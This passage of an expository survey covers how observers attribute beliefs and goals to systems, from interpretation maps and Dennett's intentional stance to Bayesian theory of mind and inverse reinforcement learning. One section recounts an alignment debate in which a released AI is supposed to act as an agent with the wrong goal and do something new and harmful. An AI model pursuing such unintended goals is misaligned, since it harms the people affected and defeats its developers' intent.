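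Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, get a broader result with fewer assumptions. The observer picks a set G of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the joint system never leaves once it is there. The attributed belief in state x is then the set of environment states that R pairs with x:

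ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

They prove that these beliefs update consistently if and only if the system can't leave R. They let the agent forget, so its new belief may be less precise than the evidence would allow. Since R lies inside G, the agent always believes that its goal is met. Every good regulator thus "has a model" only in the sense that an observer can attribute one to it.

### Whether such readings are too cheap

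By this theorem, a doorstop has a model of the door. It has only one state, so its only belief, that everything is somewhere in R, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept the result and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each new clue, and say that many systems of interest fall between the two. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

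Every deterministic machine can be interpreted as having beliefs that vary with its state, so excluding doorstops doesn't solve the problem. Let the hidden variable be an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and interpret each state as certainty that the copy is in that state too. The machine and its copy are always in the same state, so the filtering equation holds. Under this interpretation, even a washing machine has accurate beliefs about an imaginary copy of itself.

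A particular reading does restrict which systems fit it if the observer fixes it in advance. Suppose a lamp shows the result of the last toss, glowing for heads, and somebody claims that it is learning the coin's bias. If the lamp is glowing and another head comes up, its state doesn't change, so its belief can't change either. All the biases it considers possible must therefore give heads the same probability. Unless that probability is 1, a tail doesn't change the belief either, so the lamp has the same belief whether or not it glows. If the probability is 1, the glowing lamp is certain that the coin always lands heads and considers a tail impossible. The lamp doesn't learn the bias in either case, but the counter can easily be read as learning it.

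In another respect the test is too strict, because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Giving any finite machine with a sensible reading a one-in-a-billion chance, at each input, of jumping to a random state makes every transition possible. The belief after a given input then has to be the same whichever state the machine lands in, so all its states express one belief. Brains and circuits are noisy, so a usable test would have to tolerate approximate updating. In their 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues expect that a suitable equation exists, but they don't give one.

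The objection that models are too easy to attribute therefore holds against the bare claim that a system has some model, but it is much weaker against the claim that a system's states track a particular coin, under a particular model, from a particular starting belief. Several of these specific claims can still be true of one machine, which leaves the observer free to choose among them. Virgo and colleagues mention some ways to reduce that freedom: studying all the possible readings together, scoring them against one another, or giving priority to goals such as the system's own survival.

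### One belief for each state

The *free energy principle*, a theory of self-organisation from neuroscience, is less permissive because it derives the belief from the physics of the system and its surroundings. It separates internal from external states by a *Markov blanket*, a set of states chosen so that the internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket states are known. It also assumes that the system and its surroundings have together settled into a stationary distribution, so that the probabilities of their states no longer change over time.

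*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) sets out the *synchronisation map*, which sends an internal state to an external state. If the internal state is the one expected given a blanket state b, the map sends it to the external state expected given b. For example, suppose the expected internal state is 2b and the expected external state is 3b. The internal state 4 then corresponds to b = 2, so the map sends it to the external state 6. In Karl Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), the internal state stands for a bell-shaped probability distribution over external states, and the synchronisation map gives the centre of that distribution.

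Once somebody has decided where the blanket lies, each internal state corresponds to one belief, so there is no choice like the one between the rows of the counter's table. But nobody has shown that these beliefs obey a consistency equation. The theory concerns approximate inference in continuous time, and Virgo and colleagues say they don't know exactly how it relates to their own account.

Getting a single belief this way also rules out error. Suppose we move the organism to a place where the expected external state is 5b. Once things have settled there, the internal state 4 stands for 10 instead of 6, although the organism may work exactly as before. An interpretation map depends only on the machine's workings, so an observer could keep the old reading and say that the organism is now wrong about where it lives. Biehl and Virgo point out that in the original free energy literature, the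 attributed model comes from the actual environment and cannot differ from it. They add that Thomas Parr has since suggested a version in which the two can differ.

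## Attributing beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

An observer needs to see inside a system to use an interpretation map. Bob can't see inside Ann's head, but he routinely attributes beliefs to her and usually predicts her behaviour correctly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of belief on this everyday practice.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's essay "True Believers" (1981), which jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, summarises at length, compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's make-up, as one would with a rock sliding down a slope. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the make-up and assumes that the system will do what its designers intended, as most people do with computers. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as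 a rational agent, in three steps:

1. Work out what the system ought to believe. A first approximation is every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available.
2. Work out what it ought to want. For people, safety, food and comfort are good guesses.
3. Predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and relaxes that assumption as necessary. The rule in step 1 produces only true beliefs, so to attribute to Ann the false belief that the coin is heads up, Bob must also assume that nothing has happened to change her mind.

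On Dennett's view, a system believes something if that belief is part of the most predictive intentional description of it. The system needn't contain anything that corresponds to the belief. Dennett regards it as beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a real pattern, which talk of beliefs captures, but he leaves open whether their brains contain a matching pattern. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They wouldn't need to attribute beliefs to anyone, but they would miss the pattern in the behaviour. The usefulness of attributing beliefs therefore depends on the observer, but how well it predicts behaviour for a given observer is a matter of fact.

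Dennett is willing to attribute a few beliefs even to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold. These beliefs are thin because someone could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and its "cold" state would then be about the water level or the speed. A system with richer senses and more varied behaviour is harder to reassign because it would detect the change and respond to it. Dennett concludes that its beliefs are tied much more closely to its actual surroundings.

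### Transducers and imagined environments

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a mathematical version of the stance, though they don't claim that it captures everything Dennett meant. They model a system's behaviour as a *transducer*, which consists of:

- a probability distribution over the system's next output
- a rule that gives a new transducer for each possible output and each input that may arrive with it.

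The camera and lamp make a simple transducer. When lit, it outputs "glow". If the input is "heads" or "covered", it becomes the same transducer again, and if "tails", it becomes the unlit one. The definition refers to itself without end, but a method called coinduction makes it rigorous. A transducer contains the same information as a policy. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs that never arrive.

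Two lamps that are wired differently but respond identically are the same transducer. The coin-counting machine from the last section has no outputs, so it has only one possible behaviour and this observer learns nothing from it.

To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer imagines an environment for the system to act in. A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes the system's actions as its inputs. At each step it outputs a sensor value, which the system receives, and a signal that reads either "success" or "nothing", which the system doesn't receive. The system and the environment produce their outputs simultaneously, so an action can affect only later steps. The goal is to make success happen at least once, and further successes count for nothing. If V(π, ε) is the probability that policy π achieves this in teleo-environment ε, then

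V(π, ε) = Σ_{a,s} π(a) · [ε(s, success) + ε(s, nothing) · V(π′, ε′)]

where π′ and ε′ are what the policy and the environment turn into after action a, sensor value s and "nothing".

A teleo-environment is a *permissible attribution* for a system if no other policy has a higher V in it than the system's own. The observer may then say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. As with interpretation maps, the attributed beliefs can be entirely wrong.

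A teleo-environment combines beliefs and goals so closely that different combinations of the two can give the same teleo-environment. When Ann unexpectedly said "tails", she might have seen Bob's trick and wanted to win, or believed the coin showed heads and wanted Bob to win. In both cases, success follows "tails" and never "heads". Unless Ann expects to see the coin afterwards, the two explanations give the same teleo-environment.

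### Updating on a failure that may not have happened

After the system acts and receives a sensor value, its remaining behaviour is a new transducer, and the observer needs a new attribution for it. An example from McGregor and colleagues shows that the obvious method, conditioning the old attribution on the action and the sensor value, can give the wrong answer.

Whatever the system does on the first step, it has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and moving to environment X. Otherwise it fails and moves to environment Y. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y. On the next step, action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y.

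| Next action | Chance that this action brings success | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |

An optimal system chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y, even though ordinary conditioning gives X a probability of 0.9 and so favours A. In X the system has already succeeded, so A adds nothing. B brings success in Y, the only remaining case, and so raises the total probability of success from 0.9 to 1.

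In general, the attributed belief has to update on the action, the sensor value and the signal "nothing", even though the system never receives that signal and may have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. They prove that if ε is a permissible attribution for a system, then ε updated in this way is permissible for the system that results.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history without success, another policy would do better than the system's own in the updated environment. A third policy could then copy the system but switch to the better policy after exactly that history. This third policy would have a higher chance of success from the start than the system does, so the system wasn't optimal. This is a version of Bellman's principle from planning theory, which states that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal.

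The observer can restore ordinary conditioning by changing the attribution. *Single-success truncation* replaces ε with an environment that has the same sensor values but allows success only once. Every policy has the same chance of at least one success as before, so the same policies are optimal. In the truncated example, the system updates normally and gives X a probability of 0.9, but it still chooses B because it has nothing left to gain in X. The same behaviour fits both a system that is certain of Y and a system that thinks X is far more likely but no longer cares what happens there. An observer with complete knowledge of the behaviour still couldn't tell from it which description to prefer.

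### Which behaviours a goal can specify

A teleo-environment *specifies* a behaviour if that behaviour is the only optimal one, so anyone who knew the teleo-environment could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues show that the specifiable behaviours are exactly the deterministic ones, and so are not limited to a special class of purposeful systems.

Random behaviour can't be specified, because a policy with a random element is never the only optimal one. Suppose Ann tosses another coin and names whichever side it shows. Her policy is an even mixture of saying "heads" and saying "tails", so in any teleo-environment its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of those two policies therefore does at least as well as the mixture. Any other policy with a random element can be split into alternatives in the same way.

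To show that every deterministic behaviour can be specified, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs an environment for it:

1. At each step, the environment gives a random sensor value, and success occurs with probability 3/4.
2. This continues for as long as the system acts exactly as the given behaviour would.
3. After the first departure, success never occurs again.

A system that never departs fails to succeed in the first n steps with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so its chance of eventual success is 1. A system that departs at its first action has a 3/4 chance, and one that departs at its second has a 15/16 chance. However late a system departs, it might not have succeeded yet, so its chance stays below 1. Success must never be certain at any step, because later departures would then not lower the chance of success. Every sensor value must also be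 possible, because the system's response to an impossible value would not affect that chance.

The resulting attribution is trivial, because the system is simply taken to believe that it must act exactly as it does or have no chance of success. Even the bank's standing order described earlier can be described as believing that one missed payment would ruin everything. The investor, who adapts when the payout rule changes, gets the same kind of attribution. In an environment where success is impossible, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal and the attribution is permissible for any system, including a random one.

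If an agent is a system that behaves optimally for some goal under some beliefs, no test of behaviour can separate agents from other systems, even if the tester knows how the system would respond to every possible input. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The classical representation theorems of decision theory allow fewer attributions. They start from a person's preferences and recover probabilities and utilities that are unique up to fairly simple transformations, such as a change of scale. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, and very different kinds of attribution can fit the same behaviour. Their theorem doesn't rule out a test that favours some attributions over others, but the choice of which to favour needs a justification.

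### When memory runs out

The theorems above concern systems that are optimal among all possible policies. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so the observer may instead ask whether a system is optimal within a restricted class of policies. Value-laden filtering still works if the class allows a policy to switch, as in the proof, from one member's behaviour to another's after a given history. A memory limit can rule this out, because the system must remember the history to know when to switch.

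*Formalising the intentional stance 2* illustrates the failure with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle from game theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to turn off at the second, but has no memory and so can't tell how many exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a fixed probability p of continuing at each exit. Success requires continuing once and then turning off, so its probability is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy is random but uniquely optimal among memoryless policies, so the link between determinism and specification also fails.

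Now suppose the driver has continued past the first exit. Under the updated attribution, the next exit is the right one, so turning off is better than tossing a coin. But the driver still tosses a coin, so the updated attribution isn't permissible. The observer can describe the driver as trying to reach the second exit, but not as keeping track of progress towards it.

The failure can also occur without randomness. In another example, a machine must perform a special starting action and from then on repeat whatever value it last sensed. There are n possible values, and the machine has n memory states. It needs one of them to produce the starting action, so it can't repeat all n values correctly. After the start, that state only limits the machine, which looks irrational under any belief that has taken account of the start. Similarly, an observer who sees only the later steps of a person's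 behaviour might mistake the effect of limited memory for a false belief.

### Choosing the simplest description

Dennett's own reply to trivial attributions would be that they don't help anyone predict. To construct the environment that tests for a given behaviour, the observer must already know the behaviour in full. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this sort of consideration into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, by the function that it tries to maximise. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

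P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over all descriptions of that kind with more weight on simpler ones.

Three examples borrowed from Dennett compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola, so the device description is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well without searching ahead. The network's device description is a huge list of numbers, while its agent description is that it wants to win at Go.

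A triangle moving on a grid with four coloured balloons illustrates the calculation. There is one agent description for each balloon, such as "go to the red one", and each has weight 1/4. An agent takes a best move with unknown reliability between 0 and 1. A device's move depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, with unknown probabilities for each combination of the two.

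Suppose the triangle climbs a narrow staircase-shaped corridor towards the red balloon in twelve moves, alternately up and right, while the other balloons lie behind it:

- **As an agent.** It makes twelve best moves in a row, which has probability 1/13 when averaged over all levels of reliability. With the weight of 1/4, M_agent is about 1/52.
- **As a device.** It makes the same move six times in each of two contexts. Each run of six has an average probability of 1/84, so M_device is 1/84², or 1/7,056.

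The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.99. If the observer had started with 10,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and only one fitted, M_agent would be 1/130,000 and the probability would fall to about 0.05, even though the triangle's behaviour is the same.

To avoid hand-picked lists, Orseau and colleagues consider every computable description and give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because a device description may contain a general planning program with a goal plugged in. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device, with a description that is longer by a fixed amount, the length of the planner. They can restore the difference by also penalising devices for computing time. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may start to look like an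 agent. The proposed remedy is to count the length of a goal twice, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the system's behaviour.

### The modeller's own abilities

Orseau and colleagues mention that the weights could also depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. Audere's informal essay *Relative Abstracted Agency* develops this idea and arranges modelling strategies on a scale from pure goals to pure mechanism.

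| Strategy | What the modeller relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | the target's goals | an amateur predicting that a top chess program will win |
| Projecting | what the modeller would do with the target's goals | a good player facing a program they can sometimes beat |
| Psychologizing | the same, adjusted for the target's habits and weaknesses | Garry Kasparov steering the chess computer Deep Blue into positions that he thought it played badly |
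| Mechanizing | an approximate model of how the target works | a person predicting a jellyfish |
| Simulating | a faithful copy of the target | an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power |

The best strategy for predicting a target depends on how much the modeller knows about it and on which of them is the better predictor. An amateur can predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. A modeller who far outclasses the target does better by modelling its mechanism, like Dennett's imagined Martians, who predict human behaviour from physics.

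Audere proposes to measure a target's agency, relative to a modeller, by the ratio TERM/SIM, where TERM is the value to the modeller of one yes-or-no answer about the target's goals and SIM is the value of one about its physical state. The ratio should be below 1 for a rock and above 1 for a machine much smarter than the modeller. But the modeller may choose which question to ask. If the target's goals depend on its physical state, the modeller can always ask whether that state is one that corresponds to a certain goal. SIM would then never be smaller than TERM, so the ratio could never exceed 1. A reader of the essay asked how to separate the two kinds of question, and without an answer the measure isn't well defined.

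Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices of this sort. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues goals and adapts to its inputs. The observer has to decide what counts as each:

- A person holding a stick may end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.
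- A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can count as having the goal of 20 degrees.
- A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

The third point is a simple version of the no-go theorem. The first is a choice that McGregor and colleagues assume the observer has already made by fixing the inputs and outputs. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing among frames, but don't defend it over others.

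Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which depends on how well the assumption that a system maximises a given utility predicts its behaviour. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so aimless wandering is as "optimal" as a determined search. MacDermott's measure gives the mouse a score of zero, which seems sensible because the maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse is seeking cheese.

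Their question about the detail of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An observer who knew the mouse's whole policy could settle some of this by looking at what it would do if somebody swapped the cheese. Real observers never know the whole policy, so they need another experiment to test each finer description of the goal. The results depend on a frame, but they aren't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on which goals to compare and how to weight them will calculate the same probability for the triangle.

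### Predicting behaviour in new situations

People who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have debated whether the intentional stance is enough for their purposes. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the researcher Rohin Shah argued that people who warn about AI risk predict that a system will do something new and harmful after its release, usually because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour well, calling it an agent explains little, because the successful predictions all come from situations in which no catastrophe occurred. Shah concluded that arguments about AI risk also need evidence about the system's internal workings, its training or trends in the field.

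jbkjr replied that an observer can demand an intentional description that also holds in new situations. To justify one, the observer would need assumptions about the system's internal structure, but the stance would still explain what people mean by "agent". Shah agreed with this.

The formal theory doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes that the observer already knows the policy for every input. When an observer has only a finite record, many teleo-environments fit the behaviour seen so far but imply different behaviour in the next situation. Simplicity helps to choose among them only if systems tend to have simple goals, which is a claim about how the systems came to be.

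### Second-order beliefs and ways of thinking

McGregor and colleagues consider one system in one environment and leave several interacting systems to later work. A teleo-environment attributed to Ann can include Bob, but only as part of whatever produces her sensor values. It describes how she expects him to behave, but not what she thinks he believes. The observer could also interpret the imagined Bob, but would have as much freedom in doing so as in choosing a second interpretation map.

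Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Either could produce the same retreat, but the watching mouse should ignore a bluff, whereas it might treat an honest mistake as evidence about where the cheese is.

McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of affairs in different ways. For example, someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the jar, so they correspond to the same teleo-environment. Philosophers call such differences *hyperintensional*. Kripke structures can't express them either, which is part of the problem of logical omniscience.

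## Inferring beliefs by inverting a planning model

When many combinations of beliefs and goals could explain an agent's behaviour, an observer can still judge some more likely than others. The observer assigns each combination a probability before the agent acts and makes an assumption about how reliably the agent's actions serve its goals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination after the action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used this method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to model how people interpret one another's actions.

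In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) extended inverse planning to joint inferences about beliefs and desires. Their example is Harold, a student who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Perhaps he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open, or perhaps he is almost sure it is closed but needs the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he may know the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box.

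### From beliefs to actions and back

The observer starts with a *forward model*, which predicts actions from beliefs and goals. In Bayesian theory of mind this is the single-agent POMDP described earlier. The agent sees what is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by conditioning, and plans. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference as

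Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after perceiving P (together, B), D is its desires, and A is its action. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, the chance that the agent perceives P in S, the change in its beliefs, and the chance that it then chooses A.

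The last of these encodes the assumption that the agent is approximately rational. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · EU), where EU is the action's expected utility given the agent's own beliefs and preferences. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and when β is large, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest EU. In the nested planning models, the observer is at level 1 and the agent at level 0, so the agent never considers that somebody is watching.

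### One detour

Suppose Ann leaves her office, which is next to a noodle stall. A curry van sometimes parks round the corner, out of sight. Her favourite lunch is worth 8 to her and the other one 3. Walking to the corner subtracts 2 from that value, and so does walking back. Bob doesn't know which lunch she prefers, or whether she is sure the van is there or sure it is away. He gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 and sets β to 1.

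A curry lover who expects the van values the detour at 8 − 2 = 6 and stopping at the stall at 3, so she takes the detour with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e³) ≈ 0.953. Anyone else would expect to come back for noodles and would lose 4 by taking the detour.

| Favourite | She thinks the van is | Value of detour | Value of stopping | Chance of detour | Bob's probability after a detour | Bob's probability after she stops |
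|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | there | 6 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.016 |
| Curry | away | −1 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.328 |
| Noodles | there | 4 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.328 |
| Noodles | away | 4 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.328 |

If Ann walks past the stall and round the corner, Bob's probabilities that she prefers curry and that she expects the van both rise from 0.5 to 0.96. If she stops at the stall, he learns much less, because she may prefer noodles or may think the van is away. But his estimates of her preference and her belief now depend on each other, so if he later learns that she prefers curry, his probability that she thought the van was away rises from 0.66 to 0.95.

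These answers depend heavily on Bob's assumptions. Suppose it is Sunday, when the van never comes, and Bob thinks there is only a 0.02 chance that Ann expects it. The same detour then raises that probability to only 0.36, and a lapse on Ann's part becomes the better explanation. If Bob instead keeps his original prior but thinks Ann chooses carelessly (β = 0.2), the detour raises his probability that she prefers curry to only 0.61.

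### Food trucks

Baker and colleagues tested the model on short animations with a similar plot. In one, a student can see a Korean food truck from his office but walks past it to look at a second parking space behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Both the model and people who watched this inferred that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

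In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In the second, the participants couldn't see where three food carts were and had to infer their locations from the path of someone searching for his favourite. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and the average human ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
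|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model in the first experiment, so that result gives no reason to think people invert a planning model. The second experiment is better evidence, because the cues did much worse there even though Baker and colleagues fitted 48 separate weights to the ratings. The high correlation for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scene, and the model's predictions didn't track the ratings within a type.

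The main analysis excludes five further scenes because no combination of beliefs and desires made the path rational. In those scenes, the student took a longer path when a shorter one was open.

### Sentences about a player's beliefs

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, let people describe beliefs in their own words. Participants watched a player walk through a maze towards one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The keys were hidden in boxes, and the player might not know, or might be wrong about, which boxes held them. One group wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start or end. Two other groups, totalling 186 people after exclusions, rated how likely selected sentences were to be true as each of 20 scenes unfolded. The selection for each scene included some implausible sentences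 written about other scenes.

The LaBToM model first uses a language model to translate each sentence into a formula about the player's credences. The player "believes" a statement if their credence in it is at least 0.75, thinks it "might" be true at 0.2 or more, and thinks it "must" be true at 0.95 or more. LaBToM then infers those credences from the player's moves by considering every combination of a goal, an initial belief and a state of the boxes. A sentence scores 0.5 if the moves fit it and its negation equally well, and more if they fit the sentence better.

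| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player heads straight for the gem, without planning to get keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player already knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, with the best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Removing the player's ignorance from the model eliminated nearly all of the correlation, since a player who knows everything can't discover that a box is empty. Without planning, the model still tracked current beliefs to some extent, presumably because they depend partly on which boxes the player has opened. It could no longer infer initial beliefs, for which the main evidence is which box the player goes to first. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about newer language models.

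In one scene, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and turns back. At first, both the participants and LaBToM rate the sentence that the player believes box 3 is empty as more likely true than not. Their ratings fall when the player turns back, but fall less for the sentence that the player *initially* believed this. The player might have been sure at first that box 3 was empty and turned back only because there was nowhere better to look, or might just have thought box 2 was the better choice.

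Ying and colleagues chose β and the thresholds to maximise the correlation with these same ratings, so the correlation somewhat overstates how well the model fits. Translation errors lower it, and with correct translations the overall figure rises to 0.81. The fit also depends on the prior. In the group's 2024 study, where the player knew the contents of the boxes, the correlation was 0.92 with a prior that gave each sentence an even chance of being true, and 0.86 with a prior that was uniform over the possible states of the boxes. The uniform prior makes "red key in box 1 or box 2" more probable than "red key in box 1" because it is true in more states, but people apparently didn't treat it as more probable from the start.

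All these experiments measure how closely a model's inferences agree with those of human observers. The students and players are figures that researchers moved around a screen, so they had no real beliefs to check the inferences against. A model that matched the observers' ratings perfectly would also reproduce the mistakes people make about one another.

### What behaviour can't separate

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its goals into actions. They call this process a *planner*. Formally, it is a function p that takes a reward function R, which records what the agent wants, and returns a policy. Biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs all belong to the planner. The observer knows the whole policy π and looks for a pair with

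p(R) = π

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal, because every reward function fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns π.

A preference for simple explanations, such as the one Orseau and colleagues use, doesn't solve the problem either. At least three absurd explanations of Ann's behaviour are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- Ann wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
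- Ann is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- Ann wants to do anything but that, and always picks the worst action for her goal.

Given the policy, a very short program can write down any of these. No other explanation can be much simpler, because running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so every explanation must contain at least that much information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex. They also point out that any reasonable explanation has a twin of nearly the same length, with all the rewards reversed and a planner that aims for the lowest total. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an Ann who loves curry from an Ann who hates it and always chooses badly. (The length of a description depends on the programming language, so they state these results only for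 "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.)

The problem is worse than the ambiguities that researchers already knew from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring rewards from behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the agent's behaviour nor its preferences. Another ambiguity is *potential-based shaping*, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives as the reason that a common form of the method identifies rewards only partially. If Ann got 3 extra whenever she reached the corner and lost 3 whenever she left it, every complete trip would be worth the same as before, so she would behave the same way.

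Extra knowledge can remove that ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is fully determined if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. But the result takes the agent's way of choosing as given. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer watches Ann in every possible environment.

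Behaviour doesn't determine the agent's model of the world either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers which actions the agent might take in a new situation under at least one model that fits its past behaviour. Unlike Bayesian theory of mind, it assigns no probabilities to these models, so it needs fewer assumptions but may leave many actions possible.

### When the assumption about rationality is wrong

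People agree fairly often about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about goals or planners, which nobody could derive from observation alone. In Bayesian theory of mind, the choice rule with β is one such assumption. Bob can use it to reach a definite conclusion about Ann's lunch and apply that conclusion to situations he has never seen. For example, if the curry van parked beside the noodle stall, he would expect her to go straight to the van.

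The rule treats each error as independent, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose Ann prefers noodles but turns the corner every day out of habit before she remembers the stall. With his original prior and β at 1, Bob gives curry a probability of 0.96 after the first day and more than 0.999 after the second, so more evidence makes him more confident of the wrong answer. He could add habit to his list of explanations, but Ann would take the same walk if she loved curry and expected the van. If he told her that the van had gone and she still turned the corner, he could rule out that she was going for curry, but she might simply enjoy the walk.

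One remedy is to watch people when their goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose and what they believe about the effects of their actions. The paper itself proposes using examples to learn directly how behaviour maps to rewards. In the coin-naming game, Bob can assume that Ann wants the prize and infer from her answers what she believes and how often she makes mistakes. He could be wrong about her goal, and he also has to assume that she makes the same sort of mistakes at lunch.

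### New ways to represent the model

Researchers built each of the models above for one kind of situation. A Bayesian network for food trucks has a fixed set of variables, so it can't also describe three people each guessing what the others want. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's theory of mind is more like a small programming language, in which the person writes a new model for each situation. Its example is memo, a language for models of social reasoning with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", which a programmer can combine and nest for any number of agents. Facts about walls or the rules of a game come from outside the language. A young child who can't yet represent false beliefs would have a different language, and learning to represent them would mean extending it.

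Several laboratories use memo, and models written in it have supported analyses in published studies, which is evidence that the language is useful. The larger claim, that memo is itself a model of the typical adult's theory of mind, rests on worked examples.

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) replaces the planning model with a small graph that the observer builds for the particular situation. Its nodes are people and states of affairs, and its edges are attitudes such as belief and trust. The observer reconstructs what the other person has seen and heard, in what order and from whom. For example, if Sam sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, the observer should expect her to believe the label, unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore it. The graph also distinguishes a false belief, which is an edge to the wrong content, from having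 no belief, which is a missing edge.

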